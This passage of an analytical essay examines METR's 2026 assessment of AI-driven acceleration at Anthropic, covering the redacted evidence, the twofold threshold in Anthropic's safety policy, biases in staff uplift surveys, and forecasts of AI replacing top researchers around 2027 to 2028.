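Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

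The missing details matter most for claims about the future. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. An economist who believes that computing power for experiments will soon limit progress cannot check how METR reached this conclusion.

Publishing everything might not settle the matter. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A second team working independently with the same access would show how much the answer depends on who interprets the evidence. Congress or a regulator could also read the unredacted version without revealing it to competitors.

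METR kept control of its conclusions, but it needs Anthropic's permission to do such work again. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Halfway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### Above or below two

The exact size of the acceleration matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a twofold acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automated research is a plausible cause.

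In a Risk Report published in August 2026, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). The company was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

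In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Brinsa reports that METR would have preferred the public version to describe the acceleration as roughly twofold.

METR's preference seems right, because nobody can measure the acceleration well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If we read METR's October interval loosely as a probability distribution, with a median of 1.9 and a longer tail above it than below, it gives about a 40% chance that the index was rising more than twice as fast as before. A company could truthfully call that "unlikely", just as an employee who put the chance of replacement at 45% could tick "unlikely" in the survey on Opus 4.6. Decision-makers would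 learn more from the probability that the acceleration had passed the threshold.

### Working backwards from the pace of progress

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, used the assessment to estimate how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers. If overall progress has doubled and training compute is growing at its old rate, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast as before. Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress is the square root of the labour acceleration, so the researchers must be working 4 to 9 times as fast.

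Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. When progress speeds up, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so they need more and more help to maintain the new pace. This raises the estimate to perhaps 10, which Cotra considers very uncertain. It is close to the average from informal Slack polls in October 2026, in which staff voted with emoji and estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

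The match between the poll and Greenblatt's model is weaker evidence than it looks, because a poll result of 3 or 4 would also have matched a reasonable version of the model. If AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, the model implies a labour acceleration of 2.8 with an exponent of 0.7, 3.7 with 0.55, and 11 with 0.3. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Staff may also have answered about the tasks they now choose to do, as they may have done in April.

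### A trend drawn from staff surveys

Three months before METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project built a forecast partly on reported uplift. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that Anthropic's employee surveys showed coding uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. They track uplift minus 1, the gain over working without AI, which grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, or about 3.6 doublings at two months each.

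They did not use that rate as it stood. Correcting for Mythos Preview, which was above the long-term trend, gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Daniel Kokotajlo settled on 5, partly in deference to researchers who thought growth was slower. Kokotajlo put the uplift in August 2026 at 2 and assumed that it would reach 20 when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19:

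time needed = doubling time × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ doubling time × 4.25

With a doubling time of five months, this takes 21 months and ends in May 2028. With two months, it ends in spring 2027.

Lifland and colleagues accept that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that the trend still holds unless the bias has been increasing significantly. That depends partly on the kind of bias. If employees always report three times the real gain, the real gain grew from 0.08 to 1, which is still twelvefold. But if every answer is 0.2 too high, the real gain grew from 0.05 to 2.8, a factor of 56, and the true trend is steeper than the reported one. In METR's first trial, developers thought that AI had cut their time by 20%, an uplift of 1.25, when it had slowed them down. If Anthropic's starting figure of 1.25 contained a similar error, the real gain began below zero, so it had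 no doubling time.

The bias may also grow because the tools improve, even if people answer in the same way. Suppose the engineer in the earlier example of documents and pull requests answers a question about value with a figure for speed. This overstates the gain by 9 percentage points when AI halves the time for a pull request, and by 76 points when AI cuts the time from five hours to one. From the first case to the second, the reported gain grows fourfold but the real gain only threefold.

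As the previous section showed, the surveys also differed too much for anyone to assume a constant bias. The median did not rise between November 2025 and February 2026. It jumped only in April, when Anthropic switched to a Slack poll, so the change of method could account for some of the increase.

The doubling time depends heavily on which estimates are used for the start and end of the trend. Anthropic's survey of 132 staff in August 2025 gave an average of 1.5. With that as the starting point, the gain rose sixfold in eight months, doubling about every three months. Keeping the starting point of 1.25 but replacing the final 4 with Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55 gives a doubling time of about six months. Kokotajlo's calculation then ends in autumn 2028, about a year and a half later than with a doubling time of two months.

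Bias can change within months even in a randomised trial, as it did in METR's second trial when more developers refused to work without AI. The AI Futures Project used that trial's results as a rough lower bound for Kokotajlo's estimate of current uplift. This was reasonable because METR had explained the direction of the bias. Nobody has comparable information about the bias in Anthropic's surveys.

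### The forecasts of November 2026

On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say they all now expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change.

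Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's figures as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. A simple calculation gives something similar. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

times as fast. If AI's share were 50%, the result would be 1.5. With METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers and a share of 80%, it would be about 1.3. The guess about AI's share therefore affects the forecast almost as much as the measured acceleration does.

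In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. When an estimate is that surprising, either the model or the estimate may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster trusts the model's 4%, and thinks METR's team would reach a figure like 1.7 half of the time if it were true, and 10% of the time if it were not. The chance that it is true is then

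(0.04 × 0.5) ÷ (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.1) ≈ 17%

If the team would make such a mistake only 2% of the time, the chance is 51%. How much a forecaster should change their estimate therefore depends largely on how reliable a small team's judgement is, and METR has no record of similar assessments to check. Lifland and colleagues also had other evidence, and good reasons to doubt a model they had revised several times.

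They also list several simpler methods, most of which point to 2027. Extrapolating the recent pace suggests that AI will replace the best researchers by the end of 2027, as does extrapolating Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated. Extrapolating reported uplift gives mid-2028, although they warn that self-reports may overstate the uplift. These methods agree fairly well, but they all rely on one company's recent data or METR's interpretation of it. If 2026 was an unusually good year for Anthropic, all of these dates would be too early.

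When other people repeated METR's figures, they also made small changes that each made a judgement look more like a measurement. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without the limitation to well-specified tasks in its opening summary. Mowshowitz called the range of 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, although METR had only said that such figures would not surprise it. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, changed "perhaps 80%" of the acceleration to "almost all" of it.

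Some commentators thought the assessment should have changed people's minds less. Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) that AI companies had been describing this acceleration for months, so forecasters should not have needed a few people from METR, or a few more points on one graph, to believe it. Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI replacing the best researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

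Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects later dates. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two agree that their probabilities are not hugely different, and that even a 20% chance is high enough to need a plan.
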